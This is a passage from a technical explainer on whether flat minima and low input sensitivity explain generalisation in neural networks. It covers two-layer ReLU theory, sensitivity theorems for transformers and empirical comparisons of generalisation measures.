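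A second experiment varied the dimension $d$ from one to five and the number of examples $m$ from 32 to 512. At $d=5$, the error fell only like $m^{-0.1}$ without weight decay, but faster than $m^{-0.5}$ with it. For this error at $d=5$, the theory allows decay exponents between about $0.10$ and $0.33$.

### Why small weights avoid the problem

For each neuron, weight decay penalises $v_k^2+\|w_k\|^2$. Rescaling can reduce this sum to $2|v_k|\,\|w_k\|$ but no further, so weight decay in effect penalises the sum of all slope changes without the weight $g$. It therefore penalises a crease near the surface as much as one through the centre with the same slope change.

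In the example with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, each cap neuron has a slope change of $100$, so a billion of them add up to $10^{11}$ instead of $10^{-13}$. A network with small weights can contain only a few such neurons. The generalisation gap of these networks falls at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, in every dimension, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

### How the data change the answer

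The construction needs half-spaces that each cut off a few training points, and these are much easier to find for some data sets than for others. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) call this property of a data set "data shatterability" in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*.

Points on a sphere are the extreme case, because a half-space can separate any one of them from all the others. We can then assign one neuron to each training example. If the neuron's activation there is $|y_i|$ and its outgoing weight is $\pm1$, its squared gradient is $y_i^2+2$ for inputs of length $1$. Different examples use different neurons, so their gradients do not add up in any direction except that of the shared output bias. For labels of magnitude at most $D$, the largest eigenvalue is therefore at most

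$$1+\frac{D^2+2}{m}.$$

For example, take the 60,000 random points on the sphere, with coin-flip labels, that the sum of bumps memorised. They are almost certainly at least $1$ apart, so the inner product of any two is at most $\tfrac12$. The network

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i\cdot x-1)$$

then fits every label. Its largest eigenvalue is $1.00005$, so it is stable for every step size up to about $1.9999$. Its input gradient at each training point has length $2$. But at almost every new input all the neurons are off and the output is zero.

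Low curvature and a small input gradient at the training points therefore do not guarantee generalisation, even together. This is compatible with Ma and Ying's inequality, which only links curvature to the input gradient, and with the law of robustness, since the network has about 47 million weights. The construction depends on the biases. Without them, every neuron's boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, and Liang and colleagues obtain a rate of about $m^{-1/4}$ for uniformly distributed points.

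The rate changes gradually between the ball and the sphere. If the share of inputs within $\epsilon$ of the surface is of order $\epsilon^\alpha$, the lower bound on the gap is of order $m^{-2\alpha/(d-1+2\alpha)}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the rate for the uniform ball, and the exponent approaches zero as $\alpha$ does.

Low-dimensional data are harder to cut into small pieces, because only the part of a neuron's weight vector that lies along a subspace affects the neuron's behaviour there. On a line, for instance, every hyperplane reduces to a single point. If the inputs lie in a finite number of $k$-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap is at most of order $m^{-1/(2k+4)}$. The exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates, although the hidden constant may.

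Liang and colleagues compared data on a sphere with data on 20 lines, using 50 inputs and noise of variance $1$. The error relative to the true function was $1.02$ on the sphere and $0.07$ on the lines. Most neurons were active on less than 10% of the data on the sphere, while many were active on 10% to 40% on the lines. In another test, they used the same true function and noise to label 30,000 inputs. Gradient descent quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were Gaussian, but resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps when they were MNIST images.

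These experiments support the role of geometry, but the proven rate is too slow to explain the result for MNIST. With $k=10$, close to the estimated dimension of MNIST, halving the bound takes 17 million times as many images.

### Why the logistic loss is different

The logistic loss, which is standard for classification with two labels, loses its curvature as predictions become confident. For a score of $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, its second derivative with respect to the score is

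$$\Gamma(\gamma)=\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{(1+e^{-\gamma})^2},$$

which is $0.25$ at $\gamma=0$ and about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\gamma=20$.

*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* constructs flat, overfitting solutions this way. For $m$ evenly spaced inputs and any labels, the construction gives every training example a score with the correct sign and magnitude $\gamma$. The largest eigenvalue is then at most of order $(m^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$. The factor $m^2$ prevented interpolation under the squared loss, but here $e^{-\gamma}$ outweighs it when $\gamma$ is large. For 1,000 examples and $\gamma=30$, the expression is about $3\times10^{-6}$.

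A partial guarantee remains where the network is uncertain. Suppose that $m_\gamma$ of the training inputs have scores between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. For a solution with $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$,

$$1+2\int|f''(x)|\,h_\gamma(x)\,dx\ \le\ \frac{m}{m_\gamma\,\Gamma(\gamma)}\Big(\frac2\eta+2x_{\max}\hat R\Big),$$

where $h_\gamma$ is the earlier weight $g$ computed from the uncertain inputs only. The function must therefore be fairly smooth between the leftmost and rightmost of these inputs. If half the inputs are uncertain at $\gamma=1$, the factor in front of the bracket is about $10$. At $\gamma=10$ it is at least $22{,}000$. A network that is confident everywhere has no uncertain inputs at moderate $\gamma$, so the inequality gives no useful limit for it.

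Excluding such networks requires a further assumption, and it is enough that the expected loss approaches that of the true function as $m$ grows, however slowly. The network must then be uncertain at roughly the same inputs as the true function. In the interior of this uncertain region, flatness improves the rate to $m^{-2/5}$ if the network also fits the training labels there at least as well as the true function does.

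One way to satisfy the assumption is to limit the size of the weights, as weight decay does. A separate theorem in the paper bounds the generalisation gap by a quantity of order $(\|\theta\|^2/m^2)^{1/5}$, without using flatness.

In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach the overconfident solutions, especially with more data. The labels were very noisy, with the true probability of the positive label between 27% and 73%. The initialisation and the training path presumably help keep gradient descent away from these solutions, but the theorems do not describe that path.

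### Deeper networks

The limit of $2/\eta$ does not depend on depth, and the inequality $\lambda_{\max}\ge\|\bar a\|^2$ holds for any network that interpolates under the squared loss. The next step, from the average gradient to a weighted sum of slope changes, relies on each neuron in a two-layer network creating one straight crease. In a deeper network, the position and shape of a crease also depend on the earlier layers.

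Depth also changes which functions are stable. Nacson and colleagues construct a function that a network with two hidden layers can represent exactly at a stable minimum. No sequence of stable networks with one hidden layer can approximate it unless the step size shrinks to zero. The theorems for networks with one hidden layer therefore cover too small a class of functions to describe stable deep networks. However, stable networks with one hidden layer can approximate sufficiently smooth functions as closely as we like.

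A first step towards practical architectures is to add convolution. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose neurons each process small patches of the input, with the same weights for every patch. The weight $g$ then depends on the collection of all patches instead of whole inputs. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, where a fully connected network can memorise everything, the generalisation gap with patches of $q$ coordinates is at most of order $m^{-1/6+O(q/d)}$. A random point on a high-dimensional sphere is easy to isolate, but its small patches cluster around zero and overlap with those of other points.

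This advantage disappears if a half-space can isolate individual patches. Liang and colleagues construct data sets where a stable network of this type fits any labels. They also find that patches of CIFAR-10 photographs are concentrated and hard to isolate in this way. This suggests that convolution could help on real images too, although the theorem assumes uniform data on a sphere and leaves its constants unspecified.

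Nobody has proved a comparable result for networks with more layers. Each layer's output is the next layer's input data, so the geometry that determines $g$ changes during training. The theorems also assume plain gradient descent, whereas practitioners often use optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Most classifiers, including large ones, are trained with cross-entropy, which reduces to the logistic loss when there are two classes. Measurements of their flatness therefore involve a loss for which flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation, even in two-layer networks with one input.

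## Does high input sensitivity make a transformer's weights fragile?

It can when the input is long. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words, image patches or single bits. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if the output depends strongly on many tokens, tiny random changes to the weights alter the output on long sequences. Ma and Ying's inequality suggests a similar link, because it implies that a steep function needs a large weight gradient. But the inequality applies to small shifts in a numerical input. Tokens change in whole steps, so they need a different measure of input sensitivity.

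### Average sensitivity

Let the input $x$ be a string of $n$ bits, each $1$ or $-1$, and let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the same string with bit $i$ flipped. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at $x$, and its average over all $2^n$ strings, are

$$s(x,f)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f).$$

If $f$ outputs only $1$ or $-1$, each bit flip that changes the output adds $\frac14\cdot2^2=1$ to $s(x,f)$, so $s(x,f)$ is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. Hahn and Rofin use four functions as examples.

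| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | Value for $n=101$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Product of all bits | $n$ | $101$ |
| MAJORITY | The more common bit | Order $\sqrt n$ | $8.0$ |
| FIRST | The first bit | $1$ | $1$ |
| MEAN | Average of the bits | $1/n$ | $0.0099$ |

Flipping any bit changes PARITY. For 101 bits, a flip can change MAJORITY only when the vote is 51 to 50, which happens in 15.8% of strings. In those strings, flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side changes the result, so on average about $0.158\times51\approx8.0$ of the 101 possible flips do. For MEAN, each flip moves the output by $2/n$ and contributes $1/n^2$ to the sensitivity, so the $n$ flips contribute $1/n$ in total.

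### The sharpness theorem

Let $T(x;\theta)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$. Hahn and Rofin measure parameter sensitivity by the mean squared change in output when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$S_n(\rho)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T(x;\theta+\Delta)-T(x;\theta)\big)^2.$$

If the network computes its target exactly, $S_n(\rho)$ is also the average rise in its mean squared error, so it is a measure of sharpness. Suppose that the transformer has $L$ layers, represents each token by a vector of $d>12L$ numbers, and has outputs between $-1$ and $1$. Then

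$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_n(\rho)\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T)}{2n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ grows at least in proportion to $d$. If the outputs are exactly $\pm1$, the factor $2$ disappears. The language model LLaMA 7B, with $d=4{,}096$ and $L=32$, easily meets the condition on width.

For PARITY the bound is close to $1$, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero. For the other three functions, average sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to zero, so the theorem does not imply any fragility.

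The theorem lets the input length grow to infinity before the perturbation shrinks to zero. For PARITY, it therefore rules out a single perturbation size that is harmless at every length, though a small enough perturbation may still be harmless at any given length.

### Why sensitive transformers need amplification

In an attention layer, each of the $n$ positions receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The layer computes a score for each position and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If all scores lie between $-a$ and $a$, no weight can exceed $e^{2a}/n$. Flipping one bit therefore changes the average at any other position by only order $1/n$. PARITY's output must change by $2$ whatever the input length, so a later step must amplify the difference.

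Layer normalisation can do this. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon\ge0$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries are nearly equal, the division magnifies their differences.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0$ and flipping a bit changes a vector from $(0.01,-0.01)$ to $(-0.01,0.01)$. Normalisation turns these two vectors into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If a small error in the weights adds $(0.05,-0.05)$ to both vectors before normalisation, they become $(0.06,-0.06)$ and $(0.04,-0.04)$. Normalisation then turns both into $(1,-1)$, so the weight error has made the network insensitive to this bit.

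To make this precise, let $B(x)$ be the product, over all layers, of one plus the largest factor by which normalisation multiplies a vector. Hahn and Rofin show that

$$C\;\mathbb E_x\big[B(x)^2\big]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. If the weights stay fixed, a network that computes PARITY needs a mean squared amplification that grows at least like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$.

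A random change to the weights almost always destroys such amplification, because it shifts the vector entering each normalisation step by a random amount. To be amplified by a factor $K$, the shifted vector must land within a distance of order $1/K$ of the point where all differences vanish, and the probability of this falls like $K^{-(d-1)}$. For $d=128$, doubling $K$ divides the probability by $2^{127}$. This is small enough to rule out large amplification at any of the $n$ positions, for a given string and all its neighbours at once. When $d>12L$, the remaining amplification is too weak to produce an average sensitivity proportional to $n$.

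A function with much lower average sensitivity than PARITY must also differ from it on many inputs. Every function on bit strings is a sum of products of subsets of the bits, with a coefficient on each product. Its average sensitivity is the sum of each squared coefficient times the number of bits in that product. PARITY is the product of all $n$ bits. If the perturbed network has average sensitivity $A$, its coefficient on that product is at most $\sqrt{A/n}$. Its mean squared distance from PARITY is therefore at least $(1-\sqrt{A/n})^2$, which approaches $1$ as $A/n$ goes to zero.

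Implementations usually set $\varepsilon$ to a small positive number, so each normalisation step can amplify by at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about $316$ for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. If the weights are also bounded, the average sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the theorem's lower bound becomes vacuous. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how fragile a practical transformer is at a given length.

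### Sharpness and input length

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers with $d=128$ on each of the four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, ten times per length. They kept the runs with a mean squared error of at most $0.001$ and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.02$ to the weights.

| Function | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|
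| PARITY | $0.050$ | $0.88$ |
| MAJORITY | $0.0018$ | $0.67$ |
| FIRST | $0.000064$ | $0.16$ |
| MEAN | $-0.000019$ | $-0.07$ |

The ranking matches the ranking by average sensitivity, and the slope for PARITY is 28 times that for MAJORITY. At about 30 bits, the sharpness of the PARITY networks was close to the theoretical limit of $1$. The theorem describes only infinitely long inputs, so this is evidence that the effect appears at much shorter lengths.

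Averaged over 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness rose suddenly just as the training loss fell to zero. It later declined but levelled off well above zero. The trained networks also showed the predicted trade-off between weight size and amplification. For PARITY, longer inputs required larger weights or more amplification.

The theorem also has implications for length generalisation, the ability of a network trained on short inputs to succeed on longer ones. Even if some setting of the weights computes PARITY at every length, a network whose weights differ slightly from that setting will typically fail on long enough strings. Hahn and Rofin derive this from the theorem without testing it separately, but they cite earlier experiments in which transformers trained on short strings failed on longer ones.

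### Intermediate steps

Transformers handle PARITY well when they can write intermediate results to a scratchpad. The network outputs the running parity $t_i=x_i\,t_{i-1}$ after each bit. Each step depends on only two bits, so its average sensitivity is $2$ at every length, and the theorem no longer gives a lower bound on sharpness.

When Hahn and Rofin trained a small transformer this way, its sharpness hardly increased with input length and was still low at around 300 bits, even though the final answer depends on every input bit. High input sensitivity therefore makes the weights fragile when a fixed number of layers has to produce the answer in one pass, but not necessarily when the number of steps grows with the input.

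### Counting transformers by their weights

In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved an upper bound on the parameter sensitivity of transformers and used it in a covering argument over the weights.

Their main step concerns attention. If a change in the weights moves every score by at most $e$, the attention weights change by at most $2e$ in total, however many tokens there are. The error in the output then depends on the largest error at any token instead of the sum over all tokens. For $m$ training examples of length $n$, the covering number $N$ satisfies

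$$\log N\lesssim\frac{c^{\,O(L)}\,d^2\,b^2\,\|w\|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log(mn),$$

where $c$ bounds the spectral norms of the weight matrices, $b$ bounds another of their norms, and $w$ holds the output weights. With a million examples, going from a thousand tokens to a million increases the logarithm by only a third. The bound assumes that the vectors encoding each token's position are fixed. If training can adjust them freely, the dependence on length may become linear.

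Edelman and colleagues trained transformers to compute the AND of three hidden bits among many random ones. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the number of bits. With 400 bits, 100 examples led to overfitting in one run and 200 were enough in another.

The two results are compatible because they treat layer normalisation differently. Edelman and colleagues replace it with a projection onto the unit ball, which shortens long vectors but never lengthens short ones. This removes the amplification that the sharpness theorem depends on.

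Neither result implies the other. The capacity bound limits how many functions a class of transformers contains, but it does not determine which functions those are. Hahn and Rofin note in a footnote that it concerns changes to the weights, so it does not directly limit the effect of changing an input. They add in their appendix that a similar lemma for input changes would be too weak, because it would bound the effect of each flip by the largest change in any score. If a token's score is $1$ whenever its bit is $1$, every flip changes one score by a fixed amount, so the bounds for $n$ flips add up to order $n$, which is as large as the sensitivity of PARITY. They instead show that, for almost all strings, the total change in the first layer's attention weights at any position is only of order $\log n$.

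The sharpness theorem shows that some solutions are fragile, but it does not bound the generalisation gap because it does not count functions.

### How much of weight space computes sensitive functions?

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, analyse both versions of layer normalisation for weights in a fixed bounded set. When $\varepsilon>0$, a single parameter-Lipschitz constant holds for inputs of every length. But flipping one bit of an input of length $n$ then changes the output score by at most $O(1/n)$. If the scores for the two classes must differ by a fixed margin, the network can compute only constant functions once $n$ is large enough.

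When $\varepsilon=0$, they prove that for almost every setting of the weights and all large enough $n$, there are at least $n^{(d-1)/(2L)-5}$ strings on which no single bit flip changes the classification. PARITY has no such strings, so the set of weights that compute it at arbitrarily large lengths has zero volume. The same is true of FIRST, although its average sensitivity is only $1$.

FIRST is nevertheless easy to learn. In the experiments of Kövér and colleagues, every transformer trained on it at length 100 learned it perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed. One reason is that the theorem applies only at greater lengths. For $d=128$ and $L=2$, it requires about $10^{53}$ strings at $n=100$, but only $10^{30}$ exist, so it cannot apply below about 200 bits. The weights can also grow with the length. To keep half of its attention on the first of $n$ tokens, a network has to score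 that token $\log(n-1)$ higher than the others, a difference of only $6.9$ for a thousand tokens.

### The bias towards low sensitivity

If sensitive functions occupy little of weight space, randomly chosen weights should mostly give insensitive ones. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had already observed this in randomly initialised transformers, which computed functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs did, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time. The difference was smaller with the initialisations common in practice.

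The bias toward low sensitivity persists after training. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the trained networks had lower average sensitivity than that function. New transformers trained to reproduce the networks' predictions on all strings also reached flatter minima than transformers trained on the original function. Because the labels were random, lower sensitivity could not improve predictions on unseen strings.

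Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measure to images and text. They added a little noise to one token at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. By this measure, transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and fully connected networks on images, and less sensitive than LSTMs on text.

One of their experiments separates a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for using few tokens. In artificial sequences, a one-layer attention model could predict the label from a few rare tokens or from many common ones. The model relied on whichever tokens gave the lower sensitivity. It used the rare tokens when they gave a sensitivity of $0$ and the common ones $0.288$, and it used the common tokens when the values were $0.034$ for the rare ones and $0$ for the common ones.

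Vasudeva and colleagues also found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training the transformers explicitly for lower sensitivity further improved their robustness and led to flatter minima. The flatter minima do not follow from the sharpness theorem, which shows that high sensitivity causes sharpness but not that low sensitivity produces flatness.

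A bias towards low sensitivity can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on noisy bit strings and tested whether they recovered the true function. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and the transformers tended to learn the less sensitive function.

Sensitivity also does not explain every failure of transformers. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a task in which a small language model must choose the path that leads to a given node. An earlier conjecture was that the task is hard because the answer is sensitive to the single token that names this node. Frydenlund found little support for this and attributed the failure to a shortcut that the usual training method encourages.

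Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens influences the output of three larger language models, GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. The first and last tokens mattered most, but every token had some influence. Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity describes this concentration poorly, and they propose a measure that adds noise to all tokens at once. They changed the input and left the weights fixed, so their experiments do not test the link to fragile weights. The sharpness theorem covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. GPT-2 and Gemma-2B are decoders, whose positions can attend only to earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply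 to them.

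## Which sensitivity predicts generalisation in trained networks?

Neither sensitivity reliably predicts generalisation. Measures of both kinds have correlated strongly with test performance in some families of networks and hardly at all in others, and the largest studies measured only one of the two. A correlation also does not show whether lowering a sensitivity would improve a network, but training experiments can test this. Training with small worst-case perturbations of the weights usually raises test accuracy, whereas training with large worst-case perturbations of the input lowers it.

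### Measurements of input sensitivity

In 2018, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks without biases, choosing the width, depth, activation function, optimiser and initial weight scale at random. They wanted to study generalisation separately from the ability to fit, so they kept only networks that fitted every training label, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10. They also ran smaller experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

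Novak and colleagues measured input sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. On all four data sets, networks with a larger norm tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Both the gap and the norm were smaller when they used true labels instead of random ones, added shifted and flipped copies of the images, replaced a saturating activation function with ReLU, or trained with small batches instead of the full data set.

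This norm also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $s$ the difference between the two scores. Then

$$\nabla_x\,p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_x\,s.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is $0.25$ at $p=0.5$, where the network is undecided, and $0.0099$ at $p=0.99$. A network that is undecided about many test images therefore has a large average norm even if its scores vary slowly. The factor is also $0.0099$ at $p=0.01$, where the network is confident and wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. In their experiments, the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities.

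Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite in 2020. They added Gaussian noise to test images, averaged the resulting change over the class scores, and used the variance of this average as their measure. Across popular convolutional architectures trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of $0.97$ with the logarithm of the test loss. The table gives the correlations with test loss in a separate comparison of VGG and ResNet networks.

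| | Raw scores | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Response to input noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Norm of the input Jacobian | 0.414 | 0.116 |

Some of the disagreement may arise because Novak and colleagues predict a gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues predict the cross-entropy loss on test data. Dividing all scores by a number $\alpha$ changes no predicted label, but it divides the noise measure by $\alpha^2$ and, as Forouzesh and colleagues point out, the test loss by roughly $\alpha$. Differences in the scale of the scores can therefore make the noise measure correlate with test loss even if every network has the same accuracy.

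Forouzesh and colleagues also measured sensitivity before training and found that it correlated with the test loss after training. This suggests a way to choose an architecture without training the candidates, but it complicates the causal interpretation. An untrained network has learned nothing from the data, so the correlation must come from the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. The initial weights in this experiment were standard normal, so the sensitivity of an untrained fully connected network with $M$ layers of width $H$ grows like $(H/2)^M$. The usual initialisations remove this growth, so sensitivity before training no longer distinguishes networks of different widths.

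### A comparison of more than forty measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), is the best-known comparison of weight-based measures. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Repeated runs and a second data set of house-number photographs brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached $0.01$, because otherwise the training loss would predict the generalisation gap.

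Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A measure can score well by tracking a single hyperparameter. For example, one that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random would score $0.362$. They therefore computed a second score by comparing only networks that differ in one hyperparameter, then averaging over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure scores $0.11$ on this.

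| Measure | All pairs | One hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, perturbations scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound with the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

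Sharpness is high if a small worst-case perturbation of the weights can raise the training error above 10%. The scaled version of sharpness ranks about 74% of all pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound ranks only about 23% correctly, so reversing its predictions would give a better measure than sharpness. Much of the spectral bound's poor result arises because deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in this experiment, while the product of spectral norms tends to grow with the number of layers.

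The product of spectral norms is only a very loose upper bound on the input-Lipschitz constant, and Jiang and colleagues did not include the input Jacobian among the families of measures they tested. The failure of the spectral bound therefore does not show that input sensitivity fails to predict generalisation.

They also asked how much a measure helps predict the gap when the hyperparameters are already known. With the pair of known hyperparameters for which it helps least, scaled sharpness removes 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of $0.02$ removes 16.4%. Sharpness therefore adds some information, but it predicts the gap mostly because it is correlated with the hyperparameters.

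### Failures that an average hides

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging. It argues that a measure that explains generalisation should predict the effect of every change in a family of experiments, so its worst-case performance matters more than its mean performance.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect (width, depth, learning rate, amount of data or data set). They ran each setting with ten random seeds and discarded pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps differed by less than the measurement noise. This left 1.6 million rankings for 24 measures, most of which were related to those of Jiang and colleagues. Every measure ranked all the pairs of networks wrongly for at least one pair of settings.

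This standard is strict, because a measure fails if it does badly on just one pair of settings among thousands. Some measures did well on most changes, and on the house-number data alone a few were fairly reliable for 90% of changes. The breakdown by type of change is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. A flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory worked when depth increased from three to four but failed from four to five. Width was hard to test, since only 328 of 4,000 changes in width altered the gap by more than the noise.

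Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a measure can be useful without causing good generalisation. Their example is a support vector machine, whose error bound depends on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying this vector by ten after training changes the bound but none of the predictions. Length is informative only because the training rule returns short vectors when the classes are far apart. Sharpness may similarly correlate with generalisation under one training method but not under another.

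### Transformers and data augmentation

By 2023, vision transformers and fine-tuned models had replaced small convolutional networks in many applications. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its size, for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation and augmentation. Its rank correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, even after they normalised the output scores to remove the effect of confidence.

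They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, CLIP on ImageNet and BERT on a language task. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. A higher learning rate can improve or harm test accuracy depending on the setup, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation also changes. On test data from a different distribution, sharper models often had lower error.

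An experiment from March 2026 shows how augmentation can reverse the relationship. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* uses an exact formula to compute relative flatness for the last layer of a convolutional network. The table gives averages over 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with each kind of augmentation. A larger relative flatness value means a sharper solution.

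| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Relative flatness | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 82.1% | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Sharper networks had larger gaps within each row, but across rows the networks without augmentation were the flattest and had by far the largest gap. A study that varies only the optimiser and a study that varies the augmentation can therefore reach opposite conclusions with the same measure. A likely reason is that augmentation makes predictions less certain, which increases the term $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ that the formula contains for each predicted probability $\hat y$. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, is designed to make predictions less certain.

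The paper's main experiment fine-tuned 84 pretrained ResNet-18 networks with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. For these networks, the rank correlation between the measure and the gap in loss was $0.76$. It was $0.44$ for DenseNet-121 and $0.12$ for VGG-16. The paper describes the correlation as consistent across architectures, but the correlation for VGG-16 is close to zero.

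### The same test error with very different measures

A measure can also fail by changing when generalisation does not. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call such measures fragile. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and changed one setting at a time. With the Adam optimiser, the path norm differed greatly between learning rates of $0.01$ and $0.001$, although the test error barely changed. At $0.01$, the path norm was around $0.1$. At $0.001$, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

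The path norm does not change when single neurons are rescaled, so such rescaling cannot explain this. But modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them, and the path norm does not account for this. Zhang and Louis construct two training schedules that give exactly the same function at every step, although the weights grow much larger in one of them. Any measure that depends on the size of these weights therefore differs between the two schedules, while the test error is the same.

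A standard PAC-Bayes measure varied less when the optimiser changed, but it took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors differ widely.

Zhang and Louis instead recommend measures based on the function the network computes. Their example, a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training labels, ranked the three data sets correctly and rose with the share of wrong labels. However, they compute this probability by treating the network as a Gaussian process, the limit of a very wide network, so the bound cannot reflect any effect of the optimiser or the learning rate, which is what sharpness was meant to explain.

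### The flattest regions

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) drove gradient descent to the lowest sharpness a network can have. For $K$ classes and the squared loss $\frac1K\sum_j(f_j-y_j)^2$, the sharpness, or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, cannot fall below $2/K$. Raising the output bias of class $j$ by $t$ raises $f_j$ by $t$ for every input, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is $2/K$, whatever the other weights are.

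Their method searches at every step for nearly the largest step size that still guarantees convergence, and allows the loss to rise temporarily. With 5,000 training images, some runs reached a sharpness of exactly $2/K$ within about 100 steps and then stopped learning. For ten classes, their training loss was about $0.09$, the loss of a network that outputs $0.1$ for every class and every image. In at least one layer, over 95% of the neurons had outputs near zero, and the hidden layers received almost no gradient.

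Training is stable only where sharpness is below $2/\eta$, so keeping the step size $\eta$ below $K$ permits regions slightly sharper than $2/K$. Runs that had failed succeeded with this change. Similar failures occurred with SGD, vision transformers and cross-entropy loss.

*When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, presents this as evidence that the flattest solution need not be the best. Calling these points solutions is misleading, because they do not fit the training data. Galli and colleagues show that they are saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, so the result does not contradict the claim that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. A network with a constant output also has zero input sensitivity, so comparing networks by either sensitivity makes sense only when their training losses are similar.

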